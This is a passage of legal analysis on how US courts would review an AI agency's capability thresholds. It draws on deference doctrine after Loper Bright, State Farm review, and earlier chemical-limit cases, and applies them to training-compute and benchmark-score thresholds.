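Before Congress passed the APA in 1946, the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies on such questions. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), it accepted an agency's conclusion that a railroad was not a coal "producer", even though the railroad had arrangements with several mines that supplied the coal it burned. In *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), it accepted the National Labor Relations Board's finding that newsboys were "employees" with the right to bargain collectively. The Court asked only whether the Board's decision had support in the record and a reasonable basis in law.

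Justice Kagan cited both cases in her *Loper Bright* dissent as evidence that deference was older than *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, replied that they covered only decisions in which applying the statutory term was "sufficiently intertwined with the agency's factfinding". He pointed out that in *Gray* the Court deferred on whether the railroad was a producer, but decided for itself whether "other disposal" of coal included a transaction that didn't transfer ownership. He added that the Court had not deferred consistently even on fact-heavy questions. In *Davies Warehouse v. Bowles* (1944), for instance, it rejected a price regulator's view that a warehouse was not a "public utility".

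Roberts did not overrule *Gray* or *Hearst*, and he did not say how courts should now handle mixed questions under the APA. Two later cases support deference when the question is mostly factual, though both arose under other statutes.

The first, *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), concerned a rule that gives veterans the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against a disability claim is in "approximate balance". Two veterans argued that the court reviewing their claims should decide afresh whether the evidence was balanced. The Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2. It reasoned that the standard of review for a mixed question depends on whether answering it mainly requires legal or factual work. Judging whether evidence is balanced means weighing medical reports and testimony in one person's case, which is mostly factual work, so the reviewing court should look only for clear error.

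The Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) went further, because nobody disputed the facts. A family from El Salvador had sought asylum after receiving death threats, and the immigration authorities decided that the threats did not amount to "persecution". The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) explains that federal appeals courts disagreed about whether such a decision is a factual finding or a mixed question with a legal part for judges to decide afresh. The justices unanimously chose deference. *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Review for Asylum Persecution Determinations*, from the law firm Quarles, says they held that the substantial-evidence standard covers the whole decision, including the application of the statutory term to undisputed facts. A court can reverse only if any reasonable decision-maker would have had to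 reach the opposite conclusion.

The family argued that the immigration statute requires deference only for "findings of fact" and does not mention mixed questions. *SCOTUS sets high bar for overturning 'persecution' ruling* (2026) reports that the Court relied instead on *INS v. Elias-Zacarias* (1992). That case had already required asylum seekers to present evidence so compelling that no reasonable factfinder could rule against them.

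*Urias-Orellana* depends heavily on the wording and history of immigration law. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* notes that the justices left open how *Loper Bright* affects mixed questions in general. An AI agency could cite *Urias-Orellana* to show that deference on mixed questions survived *Loper Bright*, but it would need a basis for that deference in its own statute or in the APA. *Urias-Orellana* and *Bufkin* concerned decisions about individuals, so they are a better guide to a capability finding about one model than to an industry-wide threshold.

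### A worked example: "high-impact capabilities"

Suppose Congress regulates AI models with "high-impact capabilities", a phrase that also appears in the EU's AI Act. A US agency decides that a model has such capabilities if it solves at least 70% of the tasks in a certain hacking benchmark. It then tests a developer's model, which scores 72%. The agency has made four separate decisions, and a court would probably review them as follows:

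| Decision | If Congress lets the agency define the phrase | If Congress does not say who defines it |
|---|---|---|
| What the phrase means | The court checks that the definition stays within the delegated power | The court decides for itself, giving the agency's view Skidmore respect at most |
| Which test to use | Deferential review, provided that the test tracks the capability closely enough | The court first decides whether the agency may use a binding proxy at all |
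| Where to put the cut-off | Deferential review within the same limit | The number must match the statute's best reading |
| What the model scored | Deferential review of the evidence | Deferential review of the evidence |

The developer might first argue that "high-impact" refers to effects across the whole economy, so skill at hacking alone is not enough. The agency might answer that the potential for severe harm in one field is enough. Unless the statute delegates this question to the agency, the judge decides it as an ordinary question of statutory meaning.

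The choice of test is partly technical. The agency may prefer one benchmark because it resembles real attacks, while the developer prefers another because its tasks are less likely to have leaked into training data. Judges would normally defer to the agency's choice if the agency had explained it. But if the developer shows that the agency's benchmark often gives different results from more thorough evaluations, the developer can also make *Mayfield*'s legal argument that the agency has replaced Congress's standard with its own.

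The two sides might then describe the same errors differently. Suppose experts examine 100 models in depth and find that 20 have high-impact capabilities and 80 do not. The benchmark puts 24 models over the 70% line, including 6 that lack the capabilities. The developer could say that a quarter of the regulated models should not be regulated (6 of 24). The agency could say that the test wrongly catches only 7.5% of the models that lack the capabilities (6 of 80). The Texas court calculated the first percentage for the overtime rule but compared it with a limit based on the second. An agency would therefore do well to publish both and explain which one matters for its statute.

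Choosing the cut-off looks most like a policy decision. A lower score would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, and testing experts cannot determine from their expertise alone how many unnecessary safety plans are worth requiring to bring one more dangerous model under supervision. If Congress has delegated that choice to the agency, a judge should not reject a 70% cut-off merely because 75% seems better.

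The score of 72% is a fact, though the developer may still dispute how the agency obtained it. An argument that the testers gave the model the wrong number of attempts raises a factual question, while an argument that the law doesn't let the agency test a modified version and attribute the score to the original model raises something closer to a legal one. A developer may therefore do better with the second argument.

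The agency could also skip the benchmark score and find, from several kinds of evidence, that the model has high-impact capabilities. That would be a mixed question of law and fact. *Gray*, *Hearst* and *Bufkin* would support deference to the agency's judgment about the model, but the court would still decide any general dispute about what "high-impact capabilities" means.

### Is the cut-off itself an interpretation?

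A developer could object that the cut-off cannot be separated from the statute's meaning. If a model scoring 69% is exempt from every duty and one scoring 70% is subject to all of them, then in practice "high-impact" means a score of at least 70%. If that meaning is fixed at enactment, as *Loper Bright* holds, the agency could not move the cut-off to 60% the next year.

But the usual tools of interpretation cannot produce a specific number such as 70% or 10^26 operations. If every cut-off had to be the statute's one best reading, few would survive review, even where Congress plainly wanted the agency to set one. *Loper Bright* avoids this result by leaving room for Congress to delegate. Its first example of delegation, the exemption for companionship services, uses the same "defined and delimited" wording as the statute in *Mayfield*.

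The developer's argument is therefore much stronger when Congress has not delegated the power to define the phrase. The agency could still use 70% to decide which models to investigate, but it would probably have to show in each case that the model has high-impact capabilities in the statute's sense. If Congress has expressly delegated that power, the developer would have to argue that the number exceeds it.

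The Texas overtime case suggests that this test can still be demanding. The judge formally checked only the limits of the department's power, but he compared the new salary levels with 85 years of practice, calculated how many workers they would misclassify and rejected the department's account of its own data. That resembles a review of the policy choice, without the deference such choices normally receive. A well-advised developer would similarly argue that 70% catches too many models Congress did not mean to cover, rather than that it is unreasonable.

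A new AI agency would also have a shorter record to cite than the Labor Department did. Elrod thought, without giving any deference, that the salary test reflected the best reading of the statute, and she doubted whether *Skidmore* respect could matter once a court had found that reading. If it did matter, she noted, the department had earned it by using salary tests consistently for over eighty years. An agency setting its first capability threshold would have to rely mainly on evidence that its test measures what Congress wanted to regulate.

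## How closely do judges examine an agency's technical reasoning?

Once a court accepts that Congress left a technical choice to an agency, it applies the deferential arbitrary-and-capricious test. Courts vary a good deal in how strictly they apply it. In *Ohio v. EPA* (June 2024), the Supreme Court blocked a major air-pollution rule because the agency had not properly answered one objection. In *Seven County* (May 2025), it rebuked an appeals court for reading a 3,600-page agency report too critically. A developer challenging an AI threshold would rely on *Ohio*, and the agency would rely on *Seven County*.

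### The State Farm test

The usual starting point is Justice Byron White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in either airbags or automatic seatbelts, to protect people who do not buckle up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of new cars, mostly belts that people could detach and leave detached. NHTSA decided that the requirement might bring little benefit for its cost of about $1 billion, and canceled it. Insurers challenged the cancellation in court and won.

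White wrote that this kind of review is narrow, but that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. He listed four faults that would normally make a rule arbitrary. The AI examples here are hypothetical and assume that Congress has told the Commerce Department to set a threshold for models that can substantially help with a cyberattack.

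- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Officials might set the threshold just above one company's largest model to reward the company for building data centers in the United States.
- It "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". The department might count only training operations and never mention evidence that models hack much better when they get more computing time per task.
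- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence. The department might write that no model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can find unknown software flaws, when its own test reports list three that did.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it. Suppose a model solved one task in 500, after a tester had typed in most of the solution, and the department called this proof that it can attack networks unaided.

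NHTSA's clearest fault was to ignore an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective. Its statement canceling the rule did not discuss that option. Lawyers defending the cancellation later offered reasons for rejecting airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but White refused to consider reasons the agency itself had not given. He added that agencies need not discuss every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to discuss airbags because the existing standard already allowed them.

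The opinion's discussion of seatbelts is closer to a dispute over AI testing. Surveys found that drivers whose cars had automatic belts used them at more than double the rate of drivers with manual belts. NHTSA discounted the surveys because those cars would not start until the belt was fastened, and because their buyers were not typical. White accepted this, and said that courts should be most hesitant to intrude on an agency's judgment about how far field studies generalize. An agency deciding whether a benchmark score predicts success in real attacks could claim the same latitude.

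Five justices nevertheless faulted NHTSA for overlooking inertia. An automatic belt keeps working once someone reattaches it, so people who buckle up only occasionally might wear it much more often. The other four, led by Justice William Rehnquist, thought the agency's explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate. The justices agreed on the test and had the same record, but disagreed about how much explanation was enough.

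### Predictions and thin evidence

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Court had been much more lenient in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would have no significant environmental impact, although no permanent repository existed. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption, noting that the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and made cautious estimates elsewhere in its analysis. The Court said judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science".

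The argument for such deference is that nobody can prove a prediction in advance, so a court that demanded proof would in effect stop agencies from regulating new hazards until someone had been hurt. Judges are also poorly placed to make the prediction themselves.

Under *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam in Oregon when new documents suggested that it might harm fish more than expected. The Corps had its own experts review the documents and decided that it did not need another environmental study. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that decision. In such cases, a judge must still check that the agency actually considered the new information.

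In a case about an AI model, the developer and the agency would both have experts, so *Marsh* would help the agency. Under *Baltimore Gas*, an agency might get more latitude for predicting how much a model would help attackers after release than for reporting its test score, because the Court contrasted scientific predictions with "simple findings of fact". But the Court was also deferring to special expertise, which a new agency with a handful of evaluators would find harder to claim against the company that built the model.

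Agencies may also act on poor data. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had relaxed limits on owning several media outlets in one market. An appeals court objected that the commission had too little evidence about the effect on ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It noted that the FCC had repeatedly asked for evidence and received little, and that the APA imposes no general duty on agencies to commission their own studies.

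*State Farm* limits how far an agency can rely on uncertainty. Justice White accepted that the available data often do not settle an issue, but he would not let an agency "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'". It must explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more. By analogy, the Commerce Department could set a threshold without a perfect measure of hacking ability if it had asked developers for test results and received few. Its position would be weaker if it could have run a decisive test in a week and never explained why it did not.

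### The duty to answer comments

The APA generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the agency must respond to significant comments. Roughly speaking, a significant comment is one that, if correct, might require the agency to change the rule. Agencies can ignore trivial or purely speculative points.

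*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how badly one poor answer to a comment can hurt an agency's case. The EPA had written a plan to cut ozone-forming pollution that crosses state lines. As the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) explains, the agency chose the measures that would improve downwind air most cost-effectively, assuming that the plan would cover 23 states. Court orders in separate lawsuits then removed 12 of them. Commenters had asked whether the same measures would still make sense with fewer states. The EPA stated in the rule that the plan would continue to apply unchanged to whichever states remained, but did not explain why that would be reasonable.

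Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for a five-justice majority that "EPA offered no reasoned response" to the commenters, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks EPA’s cross-state air pollution plan* (2024). The Court suspended enforcement against the challengers while their lawsuit continued.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the EPA would have adopted the same plan for fewer states, since its method did not appear to depend on the number of states. SCOTUSblog quotes her as writing that the alleged error "likely had no impact on the plan". The majority replied that the government had forfeited this argument by not making it, according to the law firm Cooley.

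Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, notes that the first court orders removing states from the EPA's plan came after the agency had posted the final plan online but before its official publication. The EPA argued that its record was already closed. An AI agency could often face the same problem if an important new model appeared after it finished its analysis but before it published its rule.

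The decision temporarily blocked the plan without finally striking it down. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes that under the Clean Air Act a procedural error invalidates a rule only if the agency would probably have written a significantly different rule without it. But a temporary order may be enough for a developer of short-lived models. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* reads the case as establishing that compliance costs can justify such an order if the company cannot recover them.

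### Can Ohio and Seven County be reconciled?

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote basin in Utah. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the Surface Transportation Board to report on the project's environmental effects before approving it. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, set the approval aside because the board's report mentioned but did not fully analyze the extra drilling and refining that the railway would make possible.

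All eight participating justices voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on such reports and not to "micromanage" choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The other three agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of drilling or refining elsewhere.

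The two decisions are consistent if an agency must address every important issue but can largely choose how deeply to do so. The EPA never explained why its plan would work with fewer states, while the railway board had mentioned the drilling and refining and set a defensible limit on what it would study. Both decisions also apply a test of whether the agency reasonably explained its action. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025) notes that Kavanaugh took his version of the test from *State Farm* and *Prometheus* and called *Baltimore Gas* "black-letter administrative law", which suggests he was applying settled doctrine.

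On this reading, a developer would win if the agency had ignored its warning that a benchmark's answers had leaked into training data. The developer would probably lose if the agency had spent two pages on the leak and reasonably concluded that it barely affected the scores.

It can be hard to tell, however, whether an agency ignored an issue or treated it briefly. After *Seven County*, a trial judge still ruled against an agency for ignoring a key issue in an environmental review. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, that ruling might not survive an appeal, because an appellate judge could see the same issue as a detail.

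A more skeptical reading is that the Court adjusts its deference to suit the statute or the agency. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) argues that the justices could have decided for themselves what a "detailed" environmental statement must contain. Instead they spent a few sentences on the question and treated the contents as a matter for the agency. Since *Loper Bright*, whether a question is treated as one for the court or the agency can decide a case. The comment suggests that NEPA's unpopularity with the Court may have played a part. *Ohio* could support a similar suspicion, since the Court was strict there with a rule that burdened industry but lenient in *Seven County* with an approval that helped it.

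Two cases are weak evidence for such a pattern, and a third points the other way. In 2025 the Court ruled unanimously for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and against industry, in a dispute over the agency's refusal to authorize flavored e-cigarettes. The skeptics make a stronger point when they say that the Court has given lower courts little guidance on how to separate legal questions from technical ones. On either reading, an agency drafting an AI threshold should answer every serious objection in writing, even if only briefly.

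An AI agency should also not expect too much from *Seven County*. NEPA only requires agencies to study and report environmental effects, and Kavanaugh repeatedly wrote about "NEPA cases" as a class. A judge could therefore decide that his strongest language does not apply to a law that imposes duties on AI developers.

### What appeals courts have done since

So far, courts have clearly extended *Seven County* beyond full environmental impact statements only within NEPA. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 rulings on environmental assessments, which are shorter reports. In *Cascadia Wildlands v. Bureau of Land Management*, the Ninth Circuit called *Seven County* "fully applicable" to these assessments. The Eighth Circuit went further in *Badger Helicopters v. FAA*, reasoning that the case for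 deference had "even greater force" there because the law demands less of a short report. In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit (2026) also cited *Seven County* for the courts' "modest role" when it reviewed an environmental assessment in *Save the Sound v. FAA*.

No appeals court appears to have clearly extended *Seven County* to technical findings under another statute. Agencies have still won cases over such findings, and older precedents already give them considerable discretion. In *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA* (August 2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's decision to list PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, as hazardous substances. *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty* (Jaffe, 2026) calls the opinion an "unqualified affirmation" of the agency's power to regulate under uncertainty and traces that power to *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, decided fifty years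 earlier.

The chemicals case is a fairly close analogy to a capability finding. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*, the statute requires the EPA to determine that a substance may present "substantial danger". An AI law might similarly require a finding that a model could cause serious harm. But scientists had studied the two chemicals for many years, while an AI agency might have only a few weeks of tests on a new model.

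Deference also protects agencies that loosen their rules. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit let the EPA give steel mills more time to meet limits on hazardous emissions. Judge Neomi Rao (2026) wrote that the agency had reasonably explained why the original deadlines were technologically infeasible. A safety group challenging a decision to raise an AI threshold could lose for the same reason.

Agencies still lose some cases. In March 2026, the same court ruled 2–1 against the US Fish and Wildlife Service, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Center for Biological Diversity v. Zeldin* (2026). Environmental groups had argued that the service skipped necessary steps before finding that Florida's permit program would not jeopardize protected species.

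### When an agency changes its mind

AI thresholds would probably need frequent revision, so the rules on changing policy matter more for them than for most limits. The main case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The FCC had long tolerated isolated swear words on the air, but in 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change 5–4. Under *Fox*, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

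Suppose the Commerce Department found in 2028 that models trained with 10^26 operations are dangerous, but concluded in 2029 that they had never been dangerous and wanted to raise the threshold to 10^27. It would have to explain why its earlier finding was wrong. If it instead lowered the threshold because better algorithms had made smaller models more capable, the change would be easier to defend, since the 2028 finding could have been right at the time. But a developer halfway through an expensive training run designed to stay below the old threshold could argue that it had relied on that threshold.

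The e-cigarette case *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) shows when courts will find that an agency has changed its position. Manufacturers needed the FDA's authorization to sell their products, and the agency had published guidance on the evidence it wanted. After the FDA rejected their applications, they complained that it had changed its requirements. The full Fifth Circuit agreed and called this a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Samuel Alito found the rejections sufficiently consistent with the guidance. According to the National Law Review, the Fifth Circuit had been too eager to find a definite position in "ambiguous and caveat-filled" documents.

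An AI agency that hedges its guidance on testing would therefore find it easier to change its methods later. But developers would know less about what to prepare and could complain that they had no fair warning. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes Alito as saying that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". So a developer could not demand a fuller explanation merely because it had expected officials to be lenient with models just above the threshold.

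The FDA had told manufacturers that their marketing plans were important, then decided the applications without considering them. The Court sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to reconsider, under the correct standard, whether this error was harmless. An AI agency that asked developers for their own safety tests and then ignored the results would risk a similar challenge.

A new administration may also want to drop its predecessor's threshold without writing a new rule. The EPA tried this with its limit on fine soot particles, which it had left unchanged in 2020 and tightened in 2024. By 2026 the agency was asking the D.C. Circuit to vacate the 2024 rule, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), but the court unanimously upheld it. Officials who wanted to drop a well-supported AI threshold might likewise have to go through a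 new rulemaking and give the reasons that *Fox* requires.

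## What has made numerical limits and test methods fail in court, and how would AI measurements fare?

Agencies lose in court when they cannot connect a numerical limit to the harm Congress told them to address, or when they rely on a test they know to be wrong. They seldom lose just because the number is rough. The best examples come from chemical regulation, but they are an imperfect guide to AI because a chemical's toxicity does not change while an agency studies it, whereas developers may replace a model within months.

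### Four limits that failed

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, such as the 150 to 650 ppm that Turkish shoemakers had breathed in one set of studies, but OSHA had little evidence about the risk at 10 ppm. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could manage. It therefore asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. The 1 ppm figure came from government researchers, who had first picked it for another chemical, vinyl chloride, because it was about the lowest level that simple instruments could detect.

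The U.S. Supreme Court struck the limit down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Benzene case. The statute authorized standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices on this point, concluded that OSHA first had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk and that a lower limit would reduce it. OSHA had instead left industry to prove that some level was safe. Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on the separate ground that Congress had delegated too much power.

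In a passage that only two other justices joined, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but did not have to be precise and could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor. In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time with an estimate of the leukemia risk.

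The EPA made a different mistake with sewage sludge. In 1993 it limited ten heavy metals in sludge that people spread on land as fertilizer. Wald (1994) explained in *Leather Industries of America, Inc. v. E.P.A.* that the agency had calculated two concentrations for each metal. It derived one from 14 models of how the metal could harm people or the environment. The other was the 99th percentile, the concentration that 99% of the samples in a national survey did not exceed. Sludge qualified as "clean" and escaped further controls only if it met the stricter of the two. For chromium and selenium, the 99th percentile was stricter.

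The D.C. Circuit sent the percentile caps back to the agency because the statute required limits based on reasonably anticipated harm, and a percentile measures only how unusual a sample is. About 1% of sludge would fail the caps even if all sludge were harmless. The EPA called the caps a margin of safety, but Wald replied that such a margin must rest on an analysis of risk. The agency also asked for more leeway because nobody was required to produce sludge that met the caps. Wald rejected that argument because sludge that exceeded them was subject to real burdens. An AI agency that offered lighter duties to models below a certain score could expect a court to reject the same argument.

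Other numbers in the sludge rule also failed. The EPA capped chromium in soil at 3,000 kilograms per hectare because its field data stopped there, although those data showed no harm to plants at that level. The court called this "sheer guesswork". The selenium limit assumed that a small child would eat sludge every day for up to five years, and the agency applied it even to highway medians.

In the third case, the defect lay in the test. Aluminum smelters produce a hazardous waste called spent potliner, and the EPA banned its disposal on land unless treatment kept certain toxins from leaching out. To check this, a laboratory ground up a sample, mixed it with fluid and measured the toxins in the liquid. The procedure imitated a town landfill, where other wastes dilute the chemicals. But the main treatment company buried its potliner alone, in highly alkaline conditions that dissolve arsenic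 and fluoride. Randolph (1998), in *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, compared the limits with the liquid that actually came out of the landfill:

| Substance | Limit under the laboratory test | Level in the real landfill liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | 5.0 mg per liter | 6.55 mg per liter |
| Fluoride | 48 mg per liter | 2,228 mg per liter |

The treated waste had passed the test. The EPA admitted that the test was a poor model of these conditions but kept it without offering a good reason. Randolph wrote that a model need not fit every case perfectly but is arbitrary if it has "no rational relationship to the reality it purports to represent". The D.C. Circuit vacated the treatment standard and the disposal ban, but invited the EPA to ask for a delay so that it could write an interim standard.

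The fourth case concerned chloroform, a by-product of chlorinating drinking water. The EPA sets a health goal for each contaminant and then an enforceable limit as close to that goal as feasible. In 1994 it proposed a goal of zero for chloroform, assuming that any dose might cause cancer. By 1998 an expert panel had concluded that low doses probably do not, and the EPA agreed. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion to prevent cancer, then proposed 300 to protect the liver. But the final rule kept the goal at zero because the EPA wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-held policy.

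The statute required the "best available" science. In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter), Judge Stephen Williams wrote that this meant the evidence available when the agency acted, not evidence it expected later. The EPA's lawyer conceded that a science-based goal would fall between 70 and 300 ppb, depending on how much of people's exposure came from drinking water. Williams thought this uncertainty might have justified choosing 70, but not zero. The court vacated the goal, the EPA removed it from the regulations, and in 2006 the agency adopted 70 ppb.

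### Rough numbers that survived

Courts have also upheld limits that rested on incomplete evidence. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit voted 5–4 to uphold an order reducing lead in gasoline. The statute let the EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. No single study proved that lead from car exhaust was harming people, so the agency combined evidence about lead in air, blood and the dust that children swallow. Judge J. Skelly Wright held that danger requires only a risk of harm, and that a smaller probability can be enough when the possible harm is greater. His opinion allowed the agency to rely on "theoretical projections from imperfect data".

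*Ethyl* and *Benzene* conflict less than they seem to. The EPA had examined the evidence and concluded that lead was dangerous, whereas OSHA had acted as though it did not need to establish the risk at 10 ppm. An AI agency could likewise act before an attack occurs, but it would have to explain why it expects one.

*Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (McGarity and Wagner, 2003) reviewed thirty years of lawsuits over the EPA's predictive models. Challengers who argued only that a model could be more accurate usually lost. In one case, the D.C. Circuit accepted a bankruptcy model with a reported error rate of 15%. In another, it let regulators rely on a single measurement of a factory's discharge if they first found it "valid and representative". Challengers did much better when they proved that a model failed for a particular substance or place, because judges then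 expected the agency to answer with evidence.

The leaching test from *Columbia Falls* shows that a court can reject a test for one type of waste and accept it for others. The D.C. Circuit had already sent the test back to the EPA once, for lack of evidence that it suited mineral wastes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Edison Elec. Inst. v. EPA* (1993). In 2000 the court accepted the test for mineral wastes in general, after the EPA produced limited evidence that some of them ended up in town landfills. But it rejected the test for waste from old gas plants, because the EPA had no such evidence for that type.

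Eight years before it rejected a goal of zero for chloroform, the D.C. Circuit accepted one for perc, a dry-cleaning solvent, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *International Fabricare Inst. v. EPA*. In 2003 it also upheld limits on radioactive substances in drinking water. According to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice, the court found the EPA's use of recent federal radiation guidance consistent with the best available science, and did not require equal protection against every substance.

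McGarity and Wagner suggest that *Chlorine Chemistry* and parts of *Leather Industries* may be outliers, in which judges were stricter than usual. *Leather Industries* has also helped agencies. The citation database Syfert lists a 1996 appeals court decision that quoted it to support accepting an agency's line-drawing unless the line looks irrational. All these rulings predate *Seven County*, which may encourage judges to be more lenient.

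### Questions for an AI threshold

A judge who followed these cases would probably ask an AI agency the following:

- What danger did the agency find? Showing that developers can easily comply with a lower threshold does not show that the models above it are dangerous.
- Why did it choose this number? Ranking among the most advanced models is a good reason only if Congress wanted to regulate the most advanced models.
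- Does the measure predict what people can do with the model outside the test, and does it do so for this type of model?
- Does the number fit the best evidence the agency had when it decided, including its own?
- Did the agency acknowledge the measure's errors and explain why it accepted them?

The statute determines what danger the agency must find, so after *Loper Bright* a judge would interpret that requirement without deferring to the agency. The benzene limit and the percentile caps both failed partly because of what their statutes required, and an agency that made the same mistakes today could not expect courts to be more lenient.

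### Training compute

Compute thresholds would probably pass a basic test of rationality. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that more training compute tends to produce more capable models, and that compute tracks performance more closely than model size or dataset size does. The specific number is harder to defend. When President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, the most capable models had used at most about 5 × 10^25, so no one had measured danger at the threshold.

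If a statute told an agency to regulate models according to risk, and the agency simply copied the 10^26 threshold, it would repeat the mistake behind the percentile caps. The same threshold would be much easier to defend under a statute aimed at models more powerful than any that regulators had studied.

Compute thresholds also become outdated. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a developer could match an early-2024 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.25 × 10^25 operations two years later. Across the full range, the developer would need anywhere from roughly a third to less than a twenty-fifth of the original compute. These estimates concern general skill at predicting text, so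 they may not hold for hacking or biology. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

A developer above the threshold might gain little by proving that dangerous smaller models fall below it, since the agency could respond by lowering the threshold. It would do better to show that the threshold makes no sense for its own type of model. For example, a system trained with 2 × 10^26 operations solely to forecast the weather might be useless to a hacker. Biden's order did vary its threshold by type, setting it at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. An agency that tailored its rule this way would have to explain each number and why other unusual models did not get their own.

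Such numbers may need revision as technology improves. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how the United States once defined supercomputers for export controls by the number of operations they could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary computers kept crossing the threshold, so officials raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped working, and the controls were largely ineffective for several years.

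In *Columbia Falls*, the judges considered the damaging landfill data, even though it arrived after the EPA had issued its original rule, because the agency had since reconsidered the treatment standard. An AI agency that reconsidered its 10^26 threshold every year and decided to keep it could likewise face a new lawsuit each time, based on that year's evidence.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but a score is useful evidence only if the test measures what its name suggests, which researchers call construct validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were presented as measuring broad qualities, such as reasoning or safety, without a clear or agreed definition. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models.

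A developer would cite this review, but it would not be enough to win a case. Weaknesses across hundreds of academic benchmarks do not prove that the one an agency chose is unsound, and courts usually reject general complaints that a test could be better. But the review would make it hard for the agency to defend a test merely by pointing out that researchers commonly use it.

Scores also vary when testers run the same model again. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) found that results on popular mathematics tests changed with random seeds, prompt wording and hardware. One of those tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points. An agency that ran such a test once and found a model one point over its threshold would have a weak case. The ruling on factory discharges suggests one measurement can be enough,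 but only if the agency first shows the measurement is representative.

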